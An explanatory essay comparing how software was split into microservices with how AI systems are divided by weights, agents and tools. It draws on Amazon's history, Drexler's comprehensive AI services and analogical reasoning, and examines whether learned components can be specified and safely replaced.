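# How splitting software into services differs from splitting AI into components

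## What does it mean to split a software system or an AI system?

A large software system can run as one program or as many smaller programs that send each other requests. Engineers have built both kinds for decades, and companies have broken single programs into hundreds of pieces and occasionally recombined some of them. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) face a choice that looks similar, between one general system and many specialised ones, and some writers use the history of software to predict how it will turn out. How useful that history is depends on what "splitting" means. The word has a fairly settled meaning in software, but in AI it covers at least three different things, only one of which closely resembles what software engineers did.

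### One shop, built twice

An online shop that sells coats might start as a single program with a single database. The program has separate functions for search, stock and payment. When a customer presses "buy", the checkout function calls the stock and payment functions to check that a coat remains, take one off the count and charge the card. These calls all happen inside one running program, so the calls themselves add almost no delay.

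Engineers call a system that they build and release as one program a *monolith*. *Microservices* (2014), by James Lewis and Martin Fowler of the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes how programmers can divide a monolith into well-separated modules and run many copies of it side by side when traffic grows. Lewis and Fowler criticize how monoliths handle change and growth. For example, if an online shop is a monolith, a team that alters the search page also has to rebuild and release the payment code. If search is the busy part, the shop has to run more copies of the whole program.

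In the second version, the team splits the shop into three *services*: search, stock and payment. A service is a separately running program that does one job, and other programs can reach it only through its *interface*, the agreed form in which they send requests and receive results. The payment interface might accept an order number, an amount and a card reference, and return either "accepted" or "declined" with a reason. The rest of the shop cannot read the payment database, and its programmers need not learn which language the payment team writes in. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (Waldo, Wyant and colleagues, 1994) likewise says that nothing is known about the program receiving a call except that it supports a particular interface.

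An interface fixes only the form of an exchange. A *specification* defines which outputs are correct for which inputs. A payment specification might require the service to charge exactly the amount in the request and never charge twice for the same order number. A service that returned a well-formed "accepted" every time but billed every customer double would satisfy the interface and violate the specification.

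### What the boundary changes

The most obvious gain is that each team can release its own service when it likes. The payment team can replace its whole database, and as long as the interface stays the same, no other team has to do anything. The shop can also add capacity only where it needs it. *The Distributed Computing Manifesto*, a 1998 planning document by Amazon's engineers that their chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, published on All Things Distributed in 2022, argues that if charging credit cards becomes the bottleneck, the company can add more machines for that task. And when a faulty release takes down the search service, customers who already have a coat in the basket can still pay.

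Splitting a program into services makes the calls between its parts much slower. Waldo and colleagues put the difference in delay between a local call and a remote one at four to five orders of magnitude on the hardware of 1994. Fowler's *Microservices and the First Law of Distributed Objects* (2014) gives an example similar to the coat shop. Inside one program, a page that lists 100 products can call the price function 100 times and the availability function another 100 times. Across a network, the programmer should request all the prices and availability at once. A function that worked well inside the monolith therefore usually makes a poor service interface, and a team that splits a program has to redesign how its parts communicate.

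Waldo and colleagues thought delay was the least fundamental of the differences, since faster hardware might some day hide it. They worried more about *partial failure*, where one part of a system stops while the rest keeps running. Suppose the checkout sends a request to charge £80 and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, or the payment service may have charged the card and the network lost the reply. If the checkout tries again, the customer may pay twice, but if it gives up, the shop may keep money for a coat it never sends. Developers have to design for this case, which hardly came up in the single program.

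Splitting the database causes a related problem. A monolith with one database can wrap "remove a coat from stock" and "record the payment" in a single transaction, so that both happen or neither does. Lewis and Fowler observe that such transactions become notoriously hard to implement once stock and payment have separate databases, and designers usually let the two records be inconsistent for a while and correct mistakes afterwards, for instance with a refund. Amazon's engineers anticipated a similar problem in 1998. If a customer wants to change the delivery address on an order in progress, staff using one central database can edit a single record. In the proposed design, the order carries its own copy of the address from one processing stage to the next, so the correction has to be sent to whichever stage the order has reached.

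Moving a job from one part to another also becomes harder. Lewis and Fowler advise merging two services if a team repeatedly changes them together. They also warn that a bad division moves complexity out of the components and into the connections between them, where it is harder to see, without reducing the total.

Speed comparisons between a single program and one split into services can mislead when the two run on different amounts of hardware. *Performance Comparison between a Monolithic and a Microservice Application* (Bernsteiner, Blasisker and colleagues, 2025) compares a demonstration web shop run as a single program with a version divided into services for products, users, carts and orders. With one simulated customer, the two versions performed about equally, averaging 12 milliseconds per response for the split shop and 14 for the single program. With fifty customers, the averages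 were 197 and 1,075 milliseconds. But the split shop ran on several machines, with two copies of every service, while the single program ran on one machine of the same type. The extra machines may explain much of the gap. A fairer test would have run copies of the single program on the same number of machines.

### A short history, and a disputed case

In 1998 Amazon sold books through one program, written in C and running on five servers, as an early employee recalled in Communications of the ACM. Many engineers in that decade hoped for *distributed objects*, which would let a programmer write the same code whether the called part was in the same program or on another continent. CORBA, a leading standard of this kind, reached version 1.0 in 1991, according to the chronology in *Remote Procedure Call* (2016). The idea fell out of favour, largely for the reasons Waldo and colleagues had given.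 *Service-oriented* designs made the boundary explicit instead. Vogels told Jim Gray in ACM Queue's *A Conversation with Werner Vogels* that by 2001 Amazon's main program could no longer grow, and that a few years later the front page alone called more than 100 services. O'Reilly's *Microservices antipatterns and pitfalls* records that many other firms abandoned their service-oriented projects or ended up with hybrids. *Microservices*, a name that a group of software architects settled on in 2012, are a variety of the same approach, with small services that teams can release independently. Some teams have also gone back to fewer parts, the best known being Amazon's Prime Video in 2023, and Fowler lists Etsy and Facebook among the companies that did well with much more monolithic designs. The sequence is less clean than it looks, since Lewis and Fowler trace the microservice style back at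 least to the design principles of Unix.

People who think the trend towards splitting software is over often cite the Prime Video case. A team there had built a tool from many small cloud components to check video streams for defects. The Stack's *Amazon Prime Video team throws AWS Serverless under a bus* reported that the tool hit a hard limit at around 5% of the expected load. The team then combined all the components into a single running unit and cut its infrastructure costs by 90%. Adrian Cockcroft, who had pioneered microservices at Netflix, objected that most commentators had missed the point. He said the first version was quick to build, which suits a team still exploring a problem, and that he had long advised people to rebuild the heavily used parts later. Vogels defended the decision in All Things Distributed's *Monoliths are not dinosaurs* (2023). He thought merging services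 was worth trying when they always work on the same response, have the same scaling, performance and security needs, and belong to one team. He also noted that Amazon's storage service S3 had grown from a few microservices in 2006 to more than 300.

The Prime Video case is therefore weak evidence of a general return to monoliths. It is more useful for a question The Stack raised in passing, whether the new tool is a monolith or one large microservice. Both descriptions seem right, because the tool's formerly separate parts now run together, but the tool is still one of many services within Prime Video. Calling a system "single" or "split" is meaningful only when the level is specified, and AI has more levels to confuse.

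### Weights, contexts and agents

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very long calculations whose results depend on millions or billions of learned numbers called *weights*. *Training* sets these weights. A computer runs the model on examples, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this a great many times. *Fine-tuning* is a further and usually much smaller round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular kind of work.

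After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The *context* changes from one use to the next. It is the text the model uses as input when it produces its next output, and it may include instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Two customers chatting with the same model at the same time share its weights but have separate contexts.

*Agent* is a looser word. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Eric Drexler was inclined to use it for any system that is best thought of as goal-directed, does some kind of planning, and interacts with the world. Developers now usually make an agent by running a model in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, such as looking up an order. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the context, then the model runs again. This repeats until the task is finished.

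### Three places to cut

Suppose the coat shop adds an AI help desk, and a customer sends a photo of a torn sleeve and asks for a refund.

The shop could use a single model to inspect the photograph, apply the refund policy and write the reply. A split in the weights would instead give it three specialist models, each with its own weights, so that the team could retrain the photograph model and leave the others alone. However, a single model can learn a *shared representation*, internal features that serve many tasks at once, while separate models may each have to learn those features afresh. The team can still fine-tune all three specialists from the same starting model.

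A *mixture of experts* is an in-between arrangement whose name often causes confusion. One network contains many sub-networks, called "experts", and a small learned router sends each fragment of text through only a few of them, which saves computation. Developers do not ordinarily assign subjects to the experts, though the name suggests a panel of specialists. They train the router and experts together and release them as one model. Lewis and Fowler define a component as a unit of software that people can replace and upgrade independently, so an expert is not normally a component by their definition.

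The shop could also split the work among three running instances of the same model. One instance has the refund policy in its context and instructions to decide the claim, another has the customer's order history and instructions to look for fraud, and a third writes the letter. These are three agents on one set of weights. Conventional software has no close equivalent. When a company runs ten copies of a monolith to handle traffic, the copies are interchangeable, so this isn't considered splitting the program. Instances of a model can differ in role because their contexts differ. An *AI component*, then, may be a model or a running instance of one, provided it has its own role in a larger system. Such components commonly pass unfinished work to each other as a written summary, called a *handoff*, whereas the coat shop's services would exchange an order number and an amount.

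The last place to cut is between the model and the ordinary software it uses. The help desk needs to check the stock count and issue the refund, which it can do by sending requests to the shop's existing stock and payment services. This split most resembles the way software was split into services. The payment service can stay unchanged, with the same interface and specification, whether a request comes from the checkout page or from an agent.

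A system can be single at one of these levels and split at another. A help desk with one model, three agents and a dozen conventional services has a single set of weights but is split at the other levels. A help desk with one agent that sends photographs to a vision model and uses a language model for everything else has two sets of weights. A forecast that AI will "become monolithic" or "break up into services" means little until its author says at which level this will happen.

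### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler's technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the fullest attempt to describe advanced AI in terms of services. Much of the earlier discussion had pictured a very capable AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler proposed that general capability could instead come from *comprehensive AI services*, a growing collection of services that each perform some task with limited time and resources. The collection includes the service of developing new services, so it can expand to meet needs that existing services don't cover. "Comprehensive" here corresponds to "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Some of the services can be agents, such as a self-driving car, which must plan and make decisions. Drexler's standard example of a non-agent is translation. A very good translator may need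 to draw on history, chemistry and human motives, but it only turns text in one language into text in another. He also separates learning from use, so that one process builds and improves a service and the finished service simply runs. Whether AI will or should develop this way is disputed.

Drexler took the framing from software engineering, citing modularity, encapsulation (hiding a part's workings behind its interface) and the division between clients and servers. He therefore defined services by what they do, regardless of what performs them. He expected developers to build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones, but under his definition a thousand services could in principle run on a thousand models or on one.

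## What is software history taken to show about AI?

Writers who compare AI with software mostly agree that the history is informative, but they draw opposite predictions from it. In *From microservices to AI agents*, an article for IBM, Miha Kralj presents agents as the next stage in a long development and says they may complement, extend or even replace traditional microservices. Rotascale, a vendor, recommends a single agent that keeps the whole context and calls tools in its blog post *Multi-Agent is This Decade's Microservices Mistake*. It compares this design to the *modular monolith*, a single program with well-separated modules, which emerged from the backlash against microservices. Rotascale expects enthusiasm for multi-agent systems to peak in 2026. The single agent it recommends may call tools that run other models, so the design has one main context but not necessarily one set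 of weights.

Writers can draw such different conclusions about AI from software history because it supports at least four separate arguments. Each starts from something that happened to software and assumes that a similar cause is at work in AI. The causes differ, so a fact about AI can undermine one argument without affecting the others.

### Four arguments from one history

The most popular argument is the *swing inference*, which holds that because engineers built single programs, then split them, and in some cases joined the pieces up again, AI builders will alternate in the same way. This assumes that the alternation had a lasting cause rather than happening by chance, and that the same cause acts on AI. People who make the argument often don't name the cause. Marc Love, in *Microagent Architecture* (2026), an essay on what agent builders should learn from microservices, calls the swing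 "predictable because we have already watched it once". His example is the Prime Video merger, and he expects a similar report soon from some team that has replaced five agents with one well-written prompt.

The *boundary-cost inference* concerns where developers draw the lines between parts. Each request between two services adds delay and extra ways to fail. These problems add up when the services exchange many requests, and merging the services removes most of them. A team that tracks these problems will therefore tend to merge the parts that interact most. For the inference to apply to AI, communication between components must also cause substantial problems, and merging the components must remove most of them. The inference supports a prediction about which parts developers will join, but it gives no reason to expect them to join everything.

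The *scale inference* supports splitting. Once a program is large enough, no one person understands all of it, and the teams working on it get in each other's way. Love mentions releases that everyone has to wait for and eight teams tied to a single deployment. Interfaces help because each team has to understand only its own part and the requests that go in and out. Human limits are the main reason for the split, so anyone who applies the argument to AI has to find a limit that AI systems also reach as they grow, and show that splitting relieves it. The human limit is hard to find at the level of weights, because nobody writes a model's weights by hand or divides them among teams, and the computer that adjusts them during training doesn't have to understand them.

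The *replacement inference* is that if AI systems consist of separate components, developers will be able to change, check and swap each one as easily as the coat shop's payment team could replace its database. The team could do this freely because the rest of the shop relied only on the interface and the specification. For the same to hold in AI, someone must be able to specify what a component should do and test a replacement against that specification. The other components also must not have come to depend on undocumented behavior of the old one.

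Goyal and Bhasin (2025), in *Moving from monolithic to microservices architecture for multi-agent systems*, write that the limits of single programs led to microservices, and that a similar shift is now taking place from one general-purpose language model to groups of specialised agents. They expect this shift to bring several of the usual benefits of splitting software. Developers should be able to run more copies of only the busy agents, and to give one agent a newer or fine-tuned model without disturbing the rest. A fatal error in one agent also shouldn't crash the others.

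Goyal and Bhasin also list differences between services and agents. Services usually keep their records in an outside database, while agents carry context from one interaction to the next and have some freedom to decide what to do. But they treat these differences as design considerations and don't ask whether any of them undermines the reasons for splitting. They also start by contrasting many agents with one model that handles every task, but the "monolithic" system whose faults they then describe already contains many agents, all running in one application. Releasing those agents as separate services might fix the faults, but it wouldn't settle whether one model or several should do the work.

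### Which differences matter

Differences between agents and services are easy to list, but a long list does not settle what software history shows about AI. Philosophers of science have studied the same difficulty in other fields. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy as having a *source*, here software, and a *target*, here AI. The two are alike in some known respects, the source has a further feature, and the arguer concludes that the target plausibly has it too. The number of similarities is a poor guide to whether such an argument works. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to gather in groups because swans of the same colour do.

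In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed laying out an analogy as a table, with the features of the source in one column and the matching features of the target in the other. *Horizontal* relations are the similarities and differences between the columns. *Vertical* relations are the connections within a column, especially causes. For example, Earth and Mars both have moons, which is a horizontal similarity. That similarity supports a belief in life on Mars only if having a moon helps Earth to support life, which is a vertical relation.

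Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. She also rejected an analogy if the target was known to lack an essential property of the source. For instance, physicists had modeled heat conduction on fluid flow, but heat, unlike fluid, turned out not to be conserved. Hesse thought the analogy was no longer acceptable because conservation was so central to the theory of fluid flow.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects that nobody can say which properties are essential until they know what the analogy is for. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), he says that a good analogical argument must state clearly how the known similarities lead to the further feature in the source, and that this connection must be able to generalise. A critic then looks for a *critical disanalogy*, something that the connection depends on and that the target lacks. For example, a square has the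 largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that a cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but a difference counts against the guess only if it breaks a step in the proof about squares.

The same test applies to the four inferences. A difference between software and AI counts against an inference only if it involves whatever caused the result in software.

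Bartha claims only that a prediction that passes the test is worth investigating, not that it is probable. John Norton, another philosopher of science, doubts that there are any general rules for good analogies and thinks each one depends on particular facts about the case. On either view, someone still has to find out how AI components behave.

### Agents and microservices compared

Love's essay is a good place to apply the test because he looks for where his own comparison fails. He compares an agent's limited context to a service's separate process and data store. He compares the agent's short list of permitted tools to a narrow interface, and its written instructions to code that a team can revise and test separately. Giving simple steps to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model is like letting each team choose its own programming language.

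Crossing a boundary between services mainly adds delay, while crossing one between agents also uses *tokens*, the short pieces of text by which providers charge for a model's use. In Love's example, a lead agent sends a 3,000-token briefing to each of three helpers, which will review a code change. This uses 9,000 tokens before any helper has opened a file, and each further round of work uses the same number again. This difference doesn't weaken the boundary-cost inference, because software teams merged parts to avoid an overhead that recurred with every crossing, and that reason applies whatever unit the overhead is measured in.

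The effects of merging are a more serious problem for the comparison with software. Merging two services removes nearly all the overhead of the boundary between them, but merging two agents puts everything that either one needed into one context. The merged agent has to send this longer text to the model at every turn, although providers discount repeated text, and Love reports that models reason worse as their contexts grow. Two agents that interact heavily may therefore work better apart. A developer has to weigh the overhead of the boundary against the harm done by a crowded context, and the software cases provide little evidence about that harm.

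Love cites an internal test by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to show that separate contexts can improve results. A lead agent with helpers beat a single agent by about 90% on research tasks. However, in the same analysis, the number of tokens used explained most of the variation in performance, so greater token use may account for much of the gain. Love also limits the claim to work that divides easily. Three agents can review the same code change independently, he writes, but a coherent fix across four files requires one context that holds all four.

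Other differences on Love's list strengthen the inference about the drawbacks of boundaries between components. A service receives a request exactly as the sender wrote it, whereas an agent's summary for another agent can leave out something important. Agents also make mistakes even when the connection between them works. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time and fail independently, all five succeed only about 77% of the time. A checker that caught every failure and allowed one retry per step would raise this to about 98.8%. Love treats that figure as an upper limit because real checkers miss some failures.

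Each of these differences affects the replacement inference differently. An unwritten dependence between two agents could prevent a developer from replacing one of them, even if messages between them had no overhead, while a crowded context would not prevent it by itself.

The scale inference has a different problem. Love says that monolithic services failed mostly for organisational reasons, but that overloaded agents fail because a model's attention is limited. He says an agent with six tools almost always picks the right one, while an agent with forty, several of them overlapping, starts to pick wrongly. He illustrates this with a composite agent and gives no measurements. If he is right, developers will have to split large agents just as they split large programs, but for a reason on which software history provides no evidence, so support for the prediction would have to come from tests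 of models.

### Services, firms and lumps

Drexler's case for AI services relies on the scale and replacement inferences. He thinks people have had to divide large functions into smaller ones to make software they can understand, build and maintain, and he expects the same principles to hold for far more capable systems. He predicts that complex services will be "neither atomized nor monolithic".

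Drexler also thinks it is misleading to imagine a single all-purpose system and ask how to divide it, because AI developers more often start with the parts. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers combines components for vision, planning and speech. Amazon, by contrast, started with a working monolith and split it into services. If Drexler is right about AI, developers don't need to take a large system apart, but it is an open question whether something will later lead them to fuse the components.

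Part of Drexler's argument doesn't depend on software. Organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering overlap so little in daily work that companies have different people learn and practise them, and Drexler sees little benefit in merging them in one AI system. Scott Alexander gives a simpler version in *Book Review*, his 2019 Slate Star Codex post about Drexler's report. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but people built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

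The comparison with machines has a weakness under Bartha's test. A crane gains little from sharing parts with a gun, but mental tasks may have more in common. Alexander himself raised the case of problems with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People approach these with common sense drawn from thousands of subjects, and building it separately into every service could be wasteful. Matthew Barnett has since raised a related objection, based on general-purpose models that already do many different jobs. According to Alexander, Drexler answers that a system with such broad knowledge can still provide a service. That answer protects his definition of a service but weakens the case for expecting the system behind each service to be narrow.

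The economist Robin Hanson addressed the dispute in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, by asking how *lumpy* tasks are. Tasks are lumpy if one system that does a wide range of them is much more efficient than several systems that divide them up. Hanson had previously argued that innovation is rarely lumpy, so a small project is unlikely to improve itself suddenly and leave everyone else behind. He saw Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks. Tasks could be lumpy even if innovation is not, since thousands of small advances by many firms might add up to one system that outperforms the specialists.

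Hanson quoted several critics of Drexler. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, expected services to arrive first because structured approaches tend to need less computing power, but he thought a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. Peter McCluskey wrote that modularity normally makes software development easier but seems less important for machine learning. He distrusted Drexler's extrapolation from standard software practice, though he had little confidence in any alternative. Richard Ngo objected that interfaces people can understand would make a system uncompetitive.

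In reply, Hanson compared AI services with firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few enormous companies, but most scholars now think that even unregulated firms wouldn't grow that large. Economists who study whether a firm should make something or buy it have found that making it is favoured when the work needs close coordination with the firm's central decisions, or when a useful contract with an outside supplier is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson thought that people who write about AI were ignoring this record, and also ignoring how often people underestimate the difficulty of building large software systems without internal structure.

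The economics of firms gives the boundary-cost inference some support from outside software, but it doesn't clearly favour Drexler. A contract with a supplier works much like a specification, because it lets the buyer define acceptable work. If people can't specify what an AI component should do, or if the components' tasks are closely tied together, Hanson's own criteria favour keeping the work inside one system. His critics could therefore accept what he reports about firms and still expect large lumps in AI.

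### How many swings were there?

Of the four inferences, the swing inference relies most on a pattern without a causal explanation. Such an argument can still be plausible. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory. Metal points attracted the laboratory electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his argument as plausible because the correlation was strong. A pattern of swings could similarly support a forecast about AI if there had been many independent swings.

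Software design has switched between splitting systems and combining them only a few times, and some of the apparent swings were not reversals. The move from distributed objects to service-oriented designs, for instance, kept systems split. The later return to larger units consists mainly of decisions by particular teams. Love claims to have watched the swing "once", which is a fair count.

The moves also influenced one another. Each split design was partly an answer to the one before it, and recent mergers are partly a reaction to microservices. Firms also copied each other. The vendor Uplevel says that microservices spread through conference talks and best practices that ignored each company's circumstances. OODA Loop's *Multi-agent AI is the new microservices* similarly argues that firms don't need to "run like Google" unless they have Google's problems. Both are opinion pieces, and neither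 measures how common the copying was. But if a hundred firms split their programs after hearing the same advice, their decisions are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred.

Individual decisions also had causes specific to their time. Amazon's move to services and the Prime Video merger each came after a particular system could no longer grow. Even if AI developers swung between splitting and merging too, that would be weak evidence of a general pattern, because many of the people who now build agents remember microservices and may be repeating old habits or correcting for them.

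Supporters can answer that the comparison does not depend on the number of swings. *The Multi-Agent Stack Is Replaying the Microservices Tooling Cycle* (2026) states that agents and services are not identical. It bases the comparison on needs that arise whenever many parts work together, such as finding and identifying other parts, coordinating and observing their work, and retrying after a failure. Anyone who builds such a system has to weigh the independence of the parts against the effort of coordinating them.

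This is a better argument, but it doesn't show that builders will swing back and forth between integrated and split designs. If the costs and benefits stayed the same, sensible builders would find a good compromise and keep it. They would alternate only if the costs kept shifting back and forth, or if they followed fashion and overshot each time. Costs are certainly changing in AI. Models that cope better with long contexts make a single agent more practical, while cheap small models make it more attractive to hand routine steps to separate agents. These changes push in opposite directions, and software history doesn't show which will be stronger in a given year. Hanson is similarly cautious in Overcoming Bias, noting that many kinds of system have become more or less integrated over time without revealing much about any overall trend. The recurring trade-off gives good reason to expect that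 developers will keep moving the boundaries between AI components, but not that they will do so at regular intervals.

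## Can the behaviour of a learned component be specified?

Software engineers can often write the specifications that the replacement inference requires, and keep other components from relying on anything beyond them. This is harder for AI developers because people mostly use machine learning for tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules.

### What a specification does

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two designs for a small indexing program. The program makes new versions of each line of text by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, until every word has come first. It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

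The conventional design has one module for each processing step: reading the lines, shifting the words, sorting and printing. These modules all use the same tables in memory, so a programmer who changes how the characters are stored has to change every module. Parnas preferred a design in which one module handles storage. The others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word of line seven, and their code doesn't depend on how that character is stored. A change in the storage format then affects only one module.

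Parnas called the principle *information hiding*. Each module hides a design decision that may change, and its interface reveals as little as possible. He criticized his own preferred design because the shifting module's interface specified the order of its results, which ruled out some good ways of building it. The conventional design also had small modules with well-defined interfaces, so splitting a program doesn't by itself make its parts replaceable.

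Programmers can leave a part's workings hidden only if they know what to expect from it. A specification describes that expected behaviour. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes three benefits of having specifications. When a system produces a wrong result, engineers can compare each part's output with its specification to find the part at fault. They can also use a part without reading its code. And when they repair a part to meet its specification, the whole system should not become less correct.

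### A tax return and a photo caption

Kästner and colleagues illustrate these gains with a program that prepares tax returns. One module calculates income, another calculates deductions, some of which depend on income, and a third writes the return. Each module's output is either right or wrong for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault is in the income module.

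Repairing one module of such a program can still make the program's output wrong. Suppose the income module reports £2,000 too little and an error in the deductions module cancels the mistake. Repairing the income module would turn a correct tax return into an incorrect one. On Kästner and colleagues' account, the repair has exposed a bug that was already there, and engineers can find it by checking the deductions module against its specification.

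Their contrasting example is a photo-captioning system that Nushi, Kamar and colleagues had studied in detail in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016). It also has three parts, but each is a separately trained model. A *detector* lists words for what the photograph may contain, each with a confidence score. A *language model*, much simpler than today's, uses those words to compose 500 likely captions without access to the photograph. A *reranker* then compares the captions with the photograph and picks one. The interfaces are clear enough that a team could run the three models as separate services.

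The system captioned one photograph of a cake "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender in it. The detector had wrongly listed a blender, with a score of only 0.57. The language model composed an implausible sentence from the words it received and ranked it 108th of 500. The reranker then chose that sentence even though it contained a low-scoring word. Any of the three models could have prevented the error, and there is no specification of which one should have.

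Another photograph showed a teddy bear with glasses and a keyboard. The detector also wrongly listed a computer, and the system's caption described a teddy bear sitting on top of a computer. When the researchers corrected the detector's list, the caption got worse. It described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear.

Nushi and colleagues attribute this to the language model, which gives a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and so added a person to wear them. Kästner and colleagues find the cause hard to establish but suspect that the corrected list put more emphasis on the glasses. In the tax program, engineers could trace an exposed bug to a module that had broken its specification. Here the language model did roughly what its developers had trained it to do, which was to give ordinary sentences a higher probability.

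The captioner also resembles the design that Parnas advised against, since each model performs one processing step and passes its detailed results to the next. The detector's scores pass through the interface and influence the later models, so changing them can alter the caption even if the list of words stays the same. This applies even to the scale of the scores, which a developer might regard as an internal matter.

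### How often does a repair backfire?

Individual captions can't show whether such failures are common, so Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct each model's output for 1,000 photographs. They then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output and asked workers to judge the resulting captions.

| Output that workers corrected | Captions rated satisfactory |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
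| Detector's words | 68.0% |
| Language model's captions | 59.3% |
| Reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

On average, correcting a model helped. The gains from separate corrections add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points that the workers achieved by correcting everything, so the models were less entangled overall than the teddy bear example suggests. Correcting only the detector's verbs, however, left 57.1% of captions satisfactory, slightly fewer than with no correction, partly because the language model couldn't build sensible sentences around some of the corrected verbs.

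Improving the reranker helped most, although the designers had expected more from improving the detector. They learned this by experiment, and the full set of corrections cost $1,850. In the tax program, comparing each output with its specification would have located the fault.

### Changing anything changes everything

More generally, repairs backfire because later components adapt to the mistakes of earlier ones. Suppose the coat shop's fraud detector gives every customer a risk score ten points too high, and the shop trains a refund model on those scores. The refund model will learn to treat a score of 60 as a true risk of 50. If the fraud team then corrects the scores without warning anyone, the refund model will underestimate every customer's risk by ten points, and the shop will pay more false claims even though the fraud detector has become more accurate.

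*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, sums up the difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model learns how much to rely on each input in light of the others, so changing one input can alter how the model uses all the rest. The paper also describes chains in which each new model learns a small correction to the previous one's output. Such a chain can reach a deadlock where improving any single model makes the whole system worse. For unstable inputs, the paper recommends using a frozen version until someone has checked the new one, although the frozen version grows stale and the team has to maintain both.

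The phrase exaggerates if it means that every change does damage, since most of the corrections to the captioner helped. It is more accurate if it means that developers can't rule out damage in advance. Without a specification of the fraud model that the refund model's developers could have relied on, nobody can tell from the fraud model alone whether a change to it is safe.

Developers now more often write instructions and code around a general-purpose language model than train a chain of small models, so they do much of the adapting by hand. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build programming agents and surveyed another 80. Some interviewees had added rules and fallbacks to compensate for an earlier model's weaknesses, then found that these held back a stronger model. Lyu and colleagues reversed the older phrase to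 "change nothing, change everything", because an update by the model's provider could change an agent's behaviour when its developers had changed nothing. They also noted that a misbehaving agent may contain no single faulty statement to repair. The evidence comes from developers' own accounts, mostly at large technology companies, and doesn't measure how often updates do harm.

### What happens when the model is updated

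In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 900 test items in graduate-level knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the requests. They counted an item as reliably worse only if the difference was statistically significant and the share of correct answers had fallen by at least 20 percentage points. To check how often chance alone would produce such a result, they shuffled the models' answers at random and found almost no false alarms.

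GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 in all three subjects, but it did reliably worse on 5% of the knowledge items, 6% of the mathematics items and 8.3% of the instruction-following items. The next update improved the knowledge score again but lowered the other two by about four points each. A developer who looked only at average scores would miss most of these losses.

These percentages probably overstate what an ordinary application would lose. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models sometimes failed, because items that every model always gets right cannot be used to measure change. They excluded several well-known tests as too easy. Even among the harder items, 54% to 80% showed practically no change, depending on the subject and the update.

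The instructions given to a model also affect how much its behaviour changes after an update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Under one set of instructions, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right. Under another set, the share of correct judgements lost after an update was much higher for nearly all the model families tested.

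Replacing a model may harm specialised systems more than general ones. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a framework for research agents, cites results from the benchmark AstaBench in which putting a stronger model into existing agents modestly improved a generic agent but made several specialised agents worse. Closer tuning of the specialised agents to the old model would explain this, but the result doesn't prove that developers had tuned them that way.

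A replacement model can also inherit its predecessor's habits through the context, so changing every weight in a component may not remove the old component's influence. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) reports tests in which a strong model took over from a weak one partway through a series of tasks and received the full record of the earlier work. In the agent tasks, the strong model performed worse than when it handled the series from the start. Replacing the record with a summary moved most of the measured habits back towards normal.

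Model shutdowns are easier to count than changes in a model's behaviour. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied public code changes on GitHub that moved applications away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had withdrawn. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Many applications stopped working outright, and some failed without anyone noticing. In one app that identified dog breeds, the error-handling code returned "Golden Retriever" for every dog when the request to the model failed.

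The 82% figure is weak evidence about missing specifications, because the owner of a conventional service can shut it down too, and about 45% of the late changes that coders confirmed as genuine were planned ones that mentioned no breakage. Kim's findings on testing are more relevant. Most developers only replaced the old model's name with a new one, and few recorded any check that the new model did the same job. Only 4.5% of the change descriptions mentioned a set of evaluations, and 11% of the changes added any line of code for checking results.

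### Checking the form but not the meaning

Programmers can check some properties of a model's output exactly. A *schema* describes the permitted form of a message, so that software can check automatically whether a message fits it. The coat shop's help desk might require every refund decision to contain an order number, the word "approve" or "decline", and an amount in pounds. Some providers also prevent the model from producing text that would break the schema. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that such methods can guarantee the format, but warns that a model update may change behaviour without any visible sign.

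A decision to refund £80 for a sleeve that tore after a year of wear satisfies the schema, and so does a decision to refund a coat that arrived damaged. To tell them apart, someone has to look at the photograph and interpret the refund policy, which is the job the shop gave the model. The captioner's detector had the same problem, since its list was correctly formatted even though it included a blender that wasn't there.

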